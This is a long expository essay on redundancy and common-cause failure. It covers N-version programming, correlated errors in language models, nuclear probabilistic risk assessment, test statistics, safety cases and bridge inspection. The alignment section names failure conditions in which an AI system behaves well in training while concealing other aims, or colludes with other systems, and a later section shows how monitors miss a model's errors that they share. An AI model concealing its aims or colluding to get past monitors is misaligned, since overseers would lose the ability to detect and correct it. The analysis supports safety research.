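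The Hoan Bridge in Milwaukee shows both the benefit and the limit of redundancy. In December 2000, two of the three girders under one span cracked through their full depth. The span sagged by about a metre but did not fall. The cracks started at a welded bracing detail that the designers had repeated on every girder, so the girders meant to back each other up had the same flaw.

### Programs written separately

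Software does not wear out, so the usual argument for redundancy is weaker. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundant hardware works well because physical wear causes independent failures, and that it does not immediately follow that redundancy works as well against design faults. Two copies of one program fail on the same inputs, so the common-cause fraction is 100%. N-version programming is an attempt to solve this with diversity. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the computer runs them all, and a voter takes the majority answer.

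In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program without communicating with one another. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on a set of radar points and 15 geometric conditions. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, about 126 such cases would be expected from the programs' separate failure rates.

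A theory by Eckhardt and Lee explains how this can happen even if the programmers never meet. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. A single version then fails with a probability equal to the mean of θ. Two versions fail together with a probability equal to the mean of θ², which is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so joint failures are more common than independence would imply. Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 200, on average. If failures were independent, a pair of versions would fail together on 1 input in 40,000, but they actually do so on 1 in 400.

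Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Their extension replaces the variance with a covariance, which is small if the methods make different inputs difficult and can be negative. In principle, systems built with two well-chosen methods could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students disputed the 1986 result. They argued that a "best practice" development process could preserve independence, and cited their own experiments. The original experimenters replied that this was a conjecture until someone tested it. Les Hatton later argued that several versions could still be more reliable than one good version, despite shared failures. His critics replied that he had assumed the advantage of voting keeps growing as individual programs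 improve, and that some of the available data suggest otherwise.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raised the more basic objection that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs. Checking that would take hundreds of millions of runs, and by then the testers would have measured the pair's reliability directly and would no longer need to assume independence.

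### Language models that fail together

Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run programs, have made extra versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with such agents. It combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 made no errors in a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The observed number was 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times for the students. This ratio depends on how often the individual programs fail, so the lower figure is not evidence that the agents were more diverse.

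Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, so changing the language or the supplier did not remove it.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average is about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

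*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from voting on 224 programming problems, with 12 models and five languages. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90. Groups of five achieved 44%, raising it to 0.91. When every version came from the same model, the shares dropped to 27% and 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

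Question-answering tests show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the corresponding figures were 60% and 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

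Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where known, architecture. This seems to conflict with the programming results, where Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test and adjusted for how many tests each program failed. Errors in the answer key could also raise the agreement Kim and colleagues measured, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. It is therefore unclear whether models become less independent as they improve.

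*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, rather than from shared error.

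### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

AI developers have borrowed the idea of defence in depth for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend and avoid causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal with ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

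To find out which case is closer to the truth, they considered seven techniques and seven general conditions that might undermine them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. By their analysis, the same five conditions threaten all three:

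- capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps
- a system behaves well in training while concealing other aims
- further training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour in many other areas
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- what a system learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Using all three techniques together would therefore be somewhat like adding a third identical pump. Dung and Mai found that far fewer failure modes are shared by debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. They think this pair could cover almost all the failure modes if developers can make them work together, although both remain exposed to dangerous generalisation. They judged only Scientist AI, a proposed system that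 explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, to be free of that problem. They expect it to be less capable than ordinary systems, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

This exploratory analysis rests on argument, not measured failure rates, and some of its verdicts are inconsistent. For iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, collusion between systems is ruled out as a failure mode in the summary table but accepted as possible in the discussion. Two techniques that share a weakness can still rarely fail together if the condition that exposes it is rare.

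Dung and Mai chose to examine only techniques that work through training and design, leaving out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned system. These techniques all belong to Level 1 of the IAEA's scheme, so a developer who combined them would still have nothing equivalent to the later levels. Many training techniques also change the same model's weights, so they cannot be separated the way a reactor's pumps can be put in separate rooms. A monitor that runs as a separate program can at least have its own hardware, data and permissions.

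### Measuring and increasing diversity

One way to look for shared causes of failure is to list what the layers have in common. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups components of digital reactor controls by what they share, such as an input, a functional requirement or a design. A developer could make a similar list for a language model and its monitor, covering the base model, training data, instructions and any documents that both read. The list shows where a shared failure could start, but not how often one will occur.

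Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure relies on the fact that two texts with common patterns compress better together than separately. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

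[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two texts that compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.5. Repeating the calculation on scrambled texts made it possible to remove the effect of character frequencies and keep only the part of the distance that depended on order.

Tieman and Markou then compared these distances with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. They used a score that adjusts for wrong answers that attract most models, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 the maximum possible. It averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs of models and 0.086 for the most distant. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict shared errors, with scores of 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. The compression measure could help a developer choose between models when their internal workings are secret, but the relationship was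 weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for ability and meaning). Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and the study did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

A more direct method is to run the layers on the same cases and count how often they fail together. For a monitor, the useful figure is the share of the monitored model's errors that the monitor misses, since its miss rate on errors from other sources can be misleading. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

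Suppose a model makes a harmful error on 1 task in 100, and its monitor misses 5% of errors in a general test but 40% of that model's errors. Based on the general test, we would expect the monitor to miss 5 harmful errors in 10,000 tasks, but it would miss 40. Adding more cases of the same kind to the general test would not correct the estimate.

Developers can also make the layers work in different ways. A second language model may misunderstand an instruction in the same way as the first, but a fixed spending limit in ordinary code does not depend on either model's interpretation. Clearer specifications also help, since Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' errors to an ambiguity about how to compare angles. A layer that works differently from the others may be the better choice even if it is less accurate on average. In the example above, a crude check that misses 20% of harmful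 errors, whichever model made them, would let through 20 in 10,000 tasks, half as many as the more sophisticated monitor.

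## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A reactor with several layers of protection may run for its whole life without a serious accident, so its owner cannot find the accident rate by counting accidents. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the rate by breaking an accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, then combining the probabilities of those failures. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

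*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a way to work out which accidents could happen, how probable each one is and how much harm it would do. A Level 1 assessment follows accidents as far as damage to the fuel. Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material from the plant, and Level 3 adds the effects outside it. Most US work is at Level 1, and its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the fuel.

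### From a power cut to a damaged core

The analysis starts with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of outside power. Siu and colleagues use 0.05 a year as an example frequency for the loss of outside power at one plant, or once in 20 years on average. The other numbers in the example below are invented.

The analyst next draws an event tree, which branches at each system or human action that could stop the accident. In this plant, two diesel generators should start when outside power fails. If neither supplies power, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until its control batteries run out, so the staff must restore power before then. If either generator works, the plant can also use an electric pump. If both pumps then fail, the operators can cool the core by opening relief valves and injecting water.

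Each branch needs a probability. For a complicated system, the analyst gets it from a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The tree joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to occur. Suppose that in 1,000 demands a generator fails to start 5 times, stops while running 3 times, and is unavailable twice because a technician left a switch in the wrong position. An OR gate joins these causes, and because their probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get 1 in 100.

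An AND gate joins the two generators. With a common-cause fraction of 5%, as in the previous section, both fail on 5.9 demands in 10,000. The switchboard that both generators feed fails on another 1 in 10,000, so the plant has no emergency power on 6.9 demands in 10,000. Multiplying along each event-tree path that ends in core damage gives the following frequencies.

| Path after the loss of outside power | Calculation | Accidents per million reactor-years |
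|---|---|---|
| No emergency power; steam-driven pump fails (5%) | 0.05 × 0.00069 × 0.05 | 1.7 |
| No emergency power; pump works, but staff restore power too late (10%) | 0.05 × 0.00069 × 0.95 × 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Emergency power works; both pumps fail (0.1%) and operators fail to use the relief valves (2%) | 0.05 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.02 | 1.0 |

The total is 6.0 accidents per million reactor-years. The analyst does the same for every other initiating event and adds the results. If fires, earthquakes, broken pipes and the rest contributed another 24, the core damage frequency would be 30 per million reactor-years, or 3 in 100,000.

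### Where the numbers come from

Analysts usually estimate failure probabilities for pumps, valves and generators by starting with pooled data from many plants and updating them with a plant's own experience. Suppose the pooled data are weighted as 5 failures in 500 demands, and this plant's generators have failed twice in 50 demands. The combined estimate is 7 in 550, or 1.3%, which lies between the industry's 1% and the plant's 4%.

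Human error is harder to count, so analysts estimate its probability from the task, the time available, the instructions and the stress on the operators. In the example, the second and third paths both depend on what people do after the power fails, and together they make up more than 70% of the total.

The inputs are uncertain, so analysts often give each one a probability distribution and calculate a distribution for the result. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. With a lognormal distribution, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, because the upper tail is long. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so if two plants have the same median, the one with the wider distribution is less likely to meet them.

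### From the Reactor Safety Study to setting priorities

Early calculations often treated the parts of a reactor as independent. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems, each expected to fail only once in a hundred years (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). With a common-cause fraction of 5%, the formula in the previous section gives 5 in 10,000 per year, 500 times as high.

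The first full assessment came out of a public controversy, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might not work as well as expected, and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results from the public. A senator then asked for a probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and the NRC published the report in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

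The study changed engineers' view of which accidents mattered. It found that small breaks could contribute more to the risk than the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, which designers had concentrated on. It also drew attention to human error and common-cause failures.

In 1978 the Lewis Committee reviewed the study and praised it for making reactor safety more rational and for identifying many accident sequences. But the committee found that the study had greatly understated the error bounds on its probabilities, and blamed inadequate data, poor statistical methods, and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff not to use the results uncritically.

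In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a type of accident the study had identified as a major contributor to core damage. Investigators recommended that the NRC make more use of PRA. So the study's list of accident sequences proved useful, even though its overall probabilities had lost credibility.

In 1988 the NRC asked every US plant to look for its weaknesses, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA more widely. In the same period, findings about total power loss led it to require plants to withstand one for a specified time. It now also uses PRA to plan inspections and to help decide how large a team to send after an incident. It calls these decisions "risk-informed" because it considers safety margins and defence in depth alongside the calculated risk.

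The example tree shows how PRA helps to set priorities. Suppose the owner can afford either to halve the chance that staff restore power too late, or to halve the chance that operators fail to use the relief valves. The first change would prevent 1.6 accidents per million reactor-years and the second 0.5. If power cuts were twice as common as assumed, both benefits would double and the first change would still be better. Siu and colleagues make the general point that a difference between two results from one model is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than the results themselves.

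The ranking can still be wrong if an error affects one path more than another. An analyst who ignored common causes would calculate that both generators fail on only 1 demand in 10,000. Restoring power sooner would then appear to prevent 0.48 accidents per million reactor-years, slightly fewer than better use of the relief valves, and the owner would pick the wrong improvement.

### Predicted and observed core damage

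Raju compared PRA results with the accident record. He counted eight core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years that commercial reactors had run by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima Daiichi (2011). That is 5.2 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, 1.5 accidents would be expected over the same period, and at 1 in 100,000, 0.15 would be expected.

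If accidents were independent and the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 5,000. But a single tsunami caused all three accidents at Fukushima. Raju considers it incorrect to count them as one, since all three reactors contribute to the operating time, yet his formula assumes independent accidents. Counting them as one is a fairer test and reduces the total to six. The chance of six or more is about 1 in 200 if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, and about 1 in 65 million if it is 1 in 100,000. The record therefore practically rules out 1 in 100,000 as the average for all commercial reactors up to 2012, and makes 1 in 10,000 look doubtful.

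Raju mainly disputed the much lower figures given for new designs, including a claim of 1 in 10 million for Russian reactors in India. He calculated a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency was that low, and his conclusion held when he allowed for large improvements over time and differences between regions. However, none of the accidents involved these newer designs, so although the average for older reactors is a good reason to distrust such a low figure, it can't establish the correct one.

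In the NRC's reply, Siu and colleagues point out that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable and assumes their safety never changes. But reactors differ in design, site and operation, and owners have modified many of them after accidents and assessments. Recent estimates for 61 US reactors ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with a mean of 5 in 100,000. Published estimates from accident counts also vary, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000, depending on which reactors and accidents the analyst includes.

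The US record alone is too short to show whether the PRA estimate is accurate. It includes one core-damage accident in about 3,840 years of light-water reactor operation. The standard statistical range around that rate is 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which includes the US mean from PRA. At a rate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17%.

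The NRC is right that a world average is a poor estimate for a particular plant. But that leaves only the plant's own record to check its PRA result against, which makes the result almost impossible to check, because no single plant will run for the thousands of years required. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that accident statistics cannot validate these models, but they accept that a large gap between PRA results and the worldwide accident record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

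Engineers can check only parts of a PRA estimate against experience. Siu and colleagues report that for four of five types of safety system, PRA estimates were reasonably consistent with operating records, while the fifth had too few data. This supports the branch probabilities but can't reveal a missing event tree, which would make the calculated total too low. The Reactor Safety Study gave fire risk only cursory treatment, and analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. A later French study found that reactors could face a risk while shut down comparable to the risk during operation, which earlier assessments had neglected.

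### Why Japanese figures are so low

A comparison of similar plants in two countries also indicates how much modelling choices affect the result. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with US reactors of the same generation. Narukawa and colleagues considered accidents that begin inside the plant during power operation, and removed the contribution of internal flooding from the US results where they could identify it. The Japanese core damage frequencies were about ten times lower on average.

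Equipment explains some of the differences within Japan. Takahama units 3 and 4 switch automatically to a new source of emergency cooling water, and each has three relief valves. Their reported frequency is 0.75 per million reactor-years, compared with 3.0 at Takahama 1, which has two valves and relies on operators to make the switch. But some US reactors have similar features. An extra emergency facility that Japanese owners added after Fukushima reduces the calculated frequency by only about half.

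The failure data also differ. Japanese rates are lower for several important components, including diesel generators and some pumps, in some cases about tenfold. That might reflect better maintenance or different ways of recording failures. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the models with other data, so they could not say how much each factor contributed. They concluded that the low figures should not be read as direct measures of safety.

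The history of the estimates supports their caution. Many of the Japanese estimates are higher now than in 2004, although the plants have added safety equipment since then. That equipment cannot have made core damage more likely, so the rise suggests that the earlier assessments left something out or used optimistic numbers. US estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s.

### How much testing can prove

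For some systems, engineers can avoid the trees by testing the whole system. If it fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the probability that it passes n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a target, testers need a run so long that a system exactly at the target would get through it only 5% of the time. That requires

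n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For a target of 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000. If one test fails, n rises to about 47,000. An operator who tests a single emergency pump once a month would need 2,500 years to complete 30,000 tests. The owners of 400 similar pumps could complete them in just over six years if the pumps are interchangeable.

A simulator can put software through 30,000 demands much more quickly, but the tests must include each kind of demand as often as it will occur in use. Suppose 1% of real demands are of a difficult kind on which a program fails 1 time in 20. The program then fails on 5 real demands in 10,000. If the difficult kind makes up only 0.01% of the tests, 30,000 tests will contain about three such cases, and the program has an 86% chance of passing them all. If it does, its testers would claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, when the real probability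 is 5 in 10,000.

Very high reliability is out of reach even with perfect tests. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a long run without failure justifies. If the testers start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, then after a time t₀ without failure the probability of surviving a further time t is

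t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For 99% confidence that it will last 1,000 hours, it must already have run for 99,000 without failing. Some aircraft systems have a target of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A tester who already had strong grounds for thinking the program reliable could claim more, but would need evidence for those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development practice, experience with earlier products, diverse versions and mathematical proof. They accepted that all of these can improve software, but found that none justifies a claim of such extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence, described in the previous section, rules out diverse versions as a justification.

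These limits apply to learned systems too, and two of the conditions for testing are harder to meet. Developers need test inputs that match future use, but distribution shift can make last year's inputs unrepresentative. They also need someone to judge whether each test succeeded. This is easy when testing a pump, but slow and sometimes disputed when the answer involves a medical image or a long piece of text.

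Updates also weaken the evidence from testing, because the tests were run on the old version. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers. If testing supported a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, and an update changes 1 answer in 1,000, the old evidence supports only a bound of 11 in 10,000. Developers can tighten this bound by checking the changed answers. If 29 randomly chosen changes are all correct, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 changed answers is wrong, which lowers the combined bound to about 2 in 10,000 at somewhat lower confidence. This works for small updates to a classifier. If retraining changes a large share of the answers, little of the old evidence still applies, and if a language model words its answers differently each time, it's hard to tell which answers have changed.

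### Applying PRA to AI

A learned system with one narrow job can be a branch in an ordinary event tree. If a hospital can measure how often an X-ray classifier misses pneumonia in its own patients, an analyst can use that rate as they would use a pump's failure rate. General-purpose AI systems are much harder to fit into a tree.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives two main reasons why the method is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts with known rates. An AI system can also find new ways to fail while pursuing its objective, which a pump cannot do.

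Their framework therefore changes how assessors search for scenarios and express likelihood. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on its surroundings, and the areas of society it could affect. For each one, they hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from the system doing a task badly and from it doing a harmful task well. They then trace each path from the system to the harm, record their assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving exact values.

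Estimating each step's probability as a range suits the poor evidence, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the steps on a path to an accident are multiplied together. If an accident needs three steps and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product can be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. An assessor can still use such a range to decide which paths deserve attention, but it is too wide to show that a system meets a target of, say, 1 in 100,000.

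*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It concentrates on misuse in cyberattacks, misuse involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, and some forms of loss of control. It reports that most current models assume the probabilities of different steps are independent. This assumption is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five parameters to 45 in one with ten.

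The experts also worried about missing scenarios, as the critics of nuclear PRA had. Many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a small part of what could happen. A lower bound can help to compare precautions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. There is also no record of catastrophic AI accidents to check the models against. Nuclear analysts can use data from thousands of pump and generator failures to estimate the lower branches of their trees, while AI risk modellers often have to rely on expert judgement for every branch.

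Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different total risks but rank the same precaution first, that agreement could be enough for a decision. Nuclear experience supports this use of PRA best, but models that share a mistake will also agree. Proposals to replace scarce human experts with language models have the same problem, because the estimates would come from systems similar to the ones under assessment.

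### Safety cases

When nobody can credibly estimate the probability of failure, a developer can instead present a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer divides this broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with tests, analysis or records.

A hospital might want to use an X-ray classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first. Its main claim, that no patient with pneumonia will wait dangerously long, could rest on three smaller ones: the classifier misses fewer than 1 case in 20 at this hospital, a radiologist reads every image within a day whatever the classifier's answer, and staff switch the classifier off if the scanner changes. By the testing formula, the first of these needs 59 local pneumonia cases without a miss. The 39 cases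 from Indiana in the study by Zech and colleagues would have supported only a miss rate below about 1 in 14, even if the network had found them all. The hospital can accept a miss rate high enough to test because a radiologist still reads every image.

If a safety case depends on five claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 77%. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases for this brittleness, and add that assessors may define the setting so narrowly that they leave out awkward risks. In the hospital, the radiologists might come to trust the classifier and read the low-priority images less carefully, which would weaken the second claim without breaking any written rule.

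Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary. A model can supply estimates as evidence, and the case explains why those estimates justify a decision. The numbers are still needed, but writing a case makes clear which claims they support and which rest on judgement.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has long taken a similar approach to conventional software in reactor safety systems. It asks for evidence that the developers followed sound practice from specification to final testing, and for checks of the finished product by people independent of the developers. A learned component makes the first kind of evidence harder to provide, because a reviewer can't trace its answers back to a specification. Independent testing is still possible, but by the arithmetic above it can support only a modest claim about reliability. If a plant's safety case requires a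 stronger claim, other equipment has to make up the difference, such as a simple shutdown device that works whatever the learned component does.

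## Periodic tests and inspections

Idle safety equipment can break without anyone noticing, so owners test it at intervals. They also send inspectors to look for damage in structures that are always in use.

### Hidden and evident failures

An evident failure is noticeable in normal operation, while a hidden failure appears only when the equipment is needed or tested. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference with tyres. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover a flat spare until another tyre fails. In a refinery, the valve that should cut off fuel to a furnace can stick open without affecting production. If the furnace then malfunctions, the stuck valve can turn an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

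Evident failures can be as destructive as hidden ones, but operators learn of them and can usually make repairs. Failures in most of a reactor's emergency equipment are hidden, so the failure probabilities in a PRA depend partly on how often the owner tests the equipment.

### How often to test

Suppose a standby pump fails at a constant rate λ while idle. Staff test it every T hours and immediately repair any fault they find. At time t after a test, the probability that the pump has failed is 1 − exp(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. Averaging this over the interval gives the unavailability, the share of the time in which the pump would not work if needed:

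(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2.

In other words, a pump that fails between tests does so halfway through the interval on average, and stays broken for the other half.

If λ is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the pump is unavailable about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests (every 730 hours) and about 4% with yearly tests. It breaks down equally often in both cases, but with monthly tests the staff find out sooner.

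Testing has a cost if the pump can't respond to an emergency during the test. With an outage of τ hours per test, the total unavailability is

λT / 2 + τ / T.

This is smallest when its derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, so the best interval is

T = √(2τ / λ).

For a two-hour outage, that is √(4 / 0.00001), or about 630 hours.

| Test interval | Unavailable through hidden failure | Unavailable through testing | Total |
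|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 8.33% | 8.3% |
| 1 week | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.3% |
| 630 hours | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.6% |
| 1 month | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.4% |

The total barely changes between 630 hours and a month, so the owner can choose whichever is convenient. An error in λ also has a limited effect, because the interval varies with the inverse square root of λ. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is only twice as long as it should be. The formula leaves out the wear from each start and the chance that a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position after a test, both of which favour somewhat longer intervals.

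The timing of tests also matters when there are two identical pumps. If staff test both on the same day each year, both pumps are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The average probability that both are broken is then (λT)²/3, or 0.26%, which is higher than the 0.19% from multiplying their separate averages. Testing the second pump six months after the first lowers it to 5(λT)²/24, or 0.16%. These figures leave out failures with a shared cause, but staggered tests help with those too, because finding a fault in one pump gives staff a reason to check the other immediately.

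### Testing the right function

A test is useful only to the extent that it exercises the function that a real demand will need. Suppose a monthly test starts an emergency generator but never connects it to its full electrical load. The test would reveal a flat starting battery, but could miss a cooling fault that stops the engine after an hour at full power. If 90% of failures show up in the monthly test and the rest only in an overhaul every ten years, the unavailability, ignoring test outages, is

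0.9 × λ × 730 / 2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600 / 2 = 0.3% + 4.4% = 4.7%.

A monthly test that revealed every failure would cut this to 0.4%. Running the incomplete test more often would reduce only the first term, so the owner would gain much more from an occasional test at full load.

Some conditions are impractical to test. The generators at Fukushima Daiichi started after the earthquake, as they would in a routine test, but no start test could have shown what a flood would do to the switchgear.

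### The probability of detection

Bridge girders have no equivalent of a start test, so inspectors look for cracks, corrosion and other damage. A probability-of-detection curve gives the chance that an inspection will find a flaw of a given size. To measure it, engineers have inspectors examine specimens with known cracks, record which ones they find, and fit a curve such as

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀ / a)^k),

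where a is the length of the crack, a₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and k controls how steeply the curve rises. With a₅₀ = 5 mm and k = 3, inspectors find 11% of cracks 2.5 mm long, 50% of those 5 mm long and 89% of those 10 mm long. Each curve applies to one method under particular conditions, and poor light or thick paint would lower it.

The interval between inspections has to suit how fast a crack grows. If a crack measures 2.5, 5 and 10 mm at three successive inspections, and the chances of missing it at those sizes are 0.89, 0.5 and 0.11, then all three inspections will miss it about 1 time in 20, assuming the misses are independent. It could then become dangerous before the fourth inspection. But a bracket that hides the crack from the first inspector will probably hide it from the other two, which makes three misses more likely.

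### The Silver Bridge

The Silver Bridge, which crossed the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, hung from chains of steel bars with an eye at each end. On 15 December 1967 one of these eyebars broke, and the bridge collapsed under rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people. The fracture started from a defect only 2.5 mm deep, according to *Happy 50th Anniversary*, Hartmann and Weingroff's history of the US inspection standards.

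The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the flaw had grown over 40 years through the combined action of corrosion and stress. When engineers designed the bridge in 1927, they did not know that this type of material could crack this way in ordinary rural conditions. The flaw was hidden, and no inspection method available at the time of the investigation could have found it without taking the joint apart. The probability of detection was therefore practically zero, no matter how often inspectors examined the bridge.

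The inspections had been poor in any case. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reports the board's finding that nobody had inspected the bridge thoroughly for 16 years. In that time, road workers had only looked at the chains through binoculars from the deck. The board found severe corrosion in many parts of the structure and said complete inspections would have given the state much more information about it.

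Congress responded in 1968 with a law calling for national bridge inspection standards, which took effect on 27 April 1971. The standards required trained inspectors to examine each bridge at least every two years and required states to keep written reports. They at first covered only bridges on federally aided highways, but the government extended them to bridges on all public roads in 1979. In 1988 it added requirements for underwater inspection and for bridges that could collapse if a single steel member fractured.

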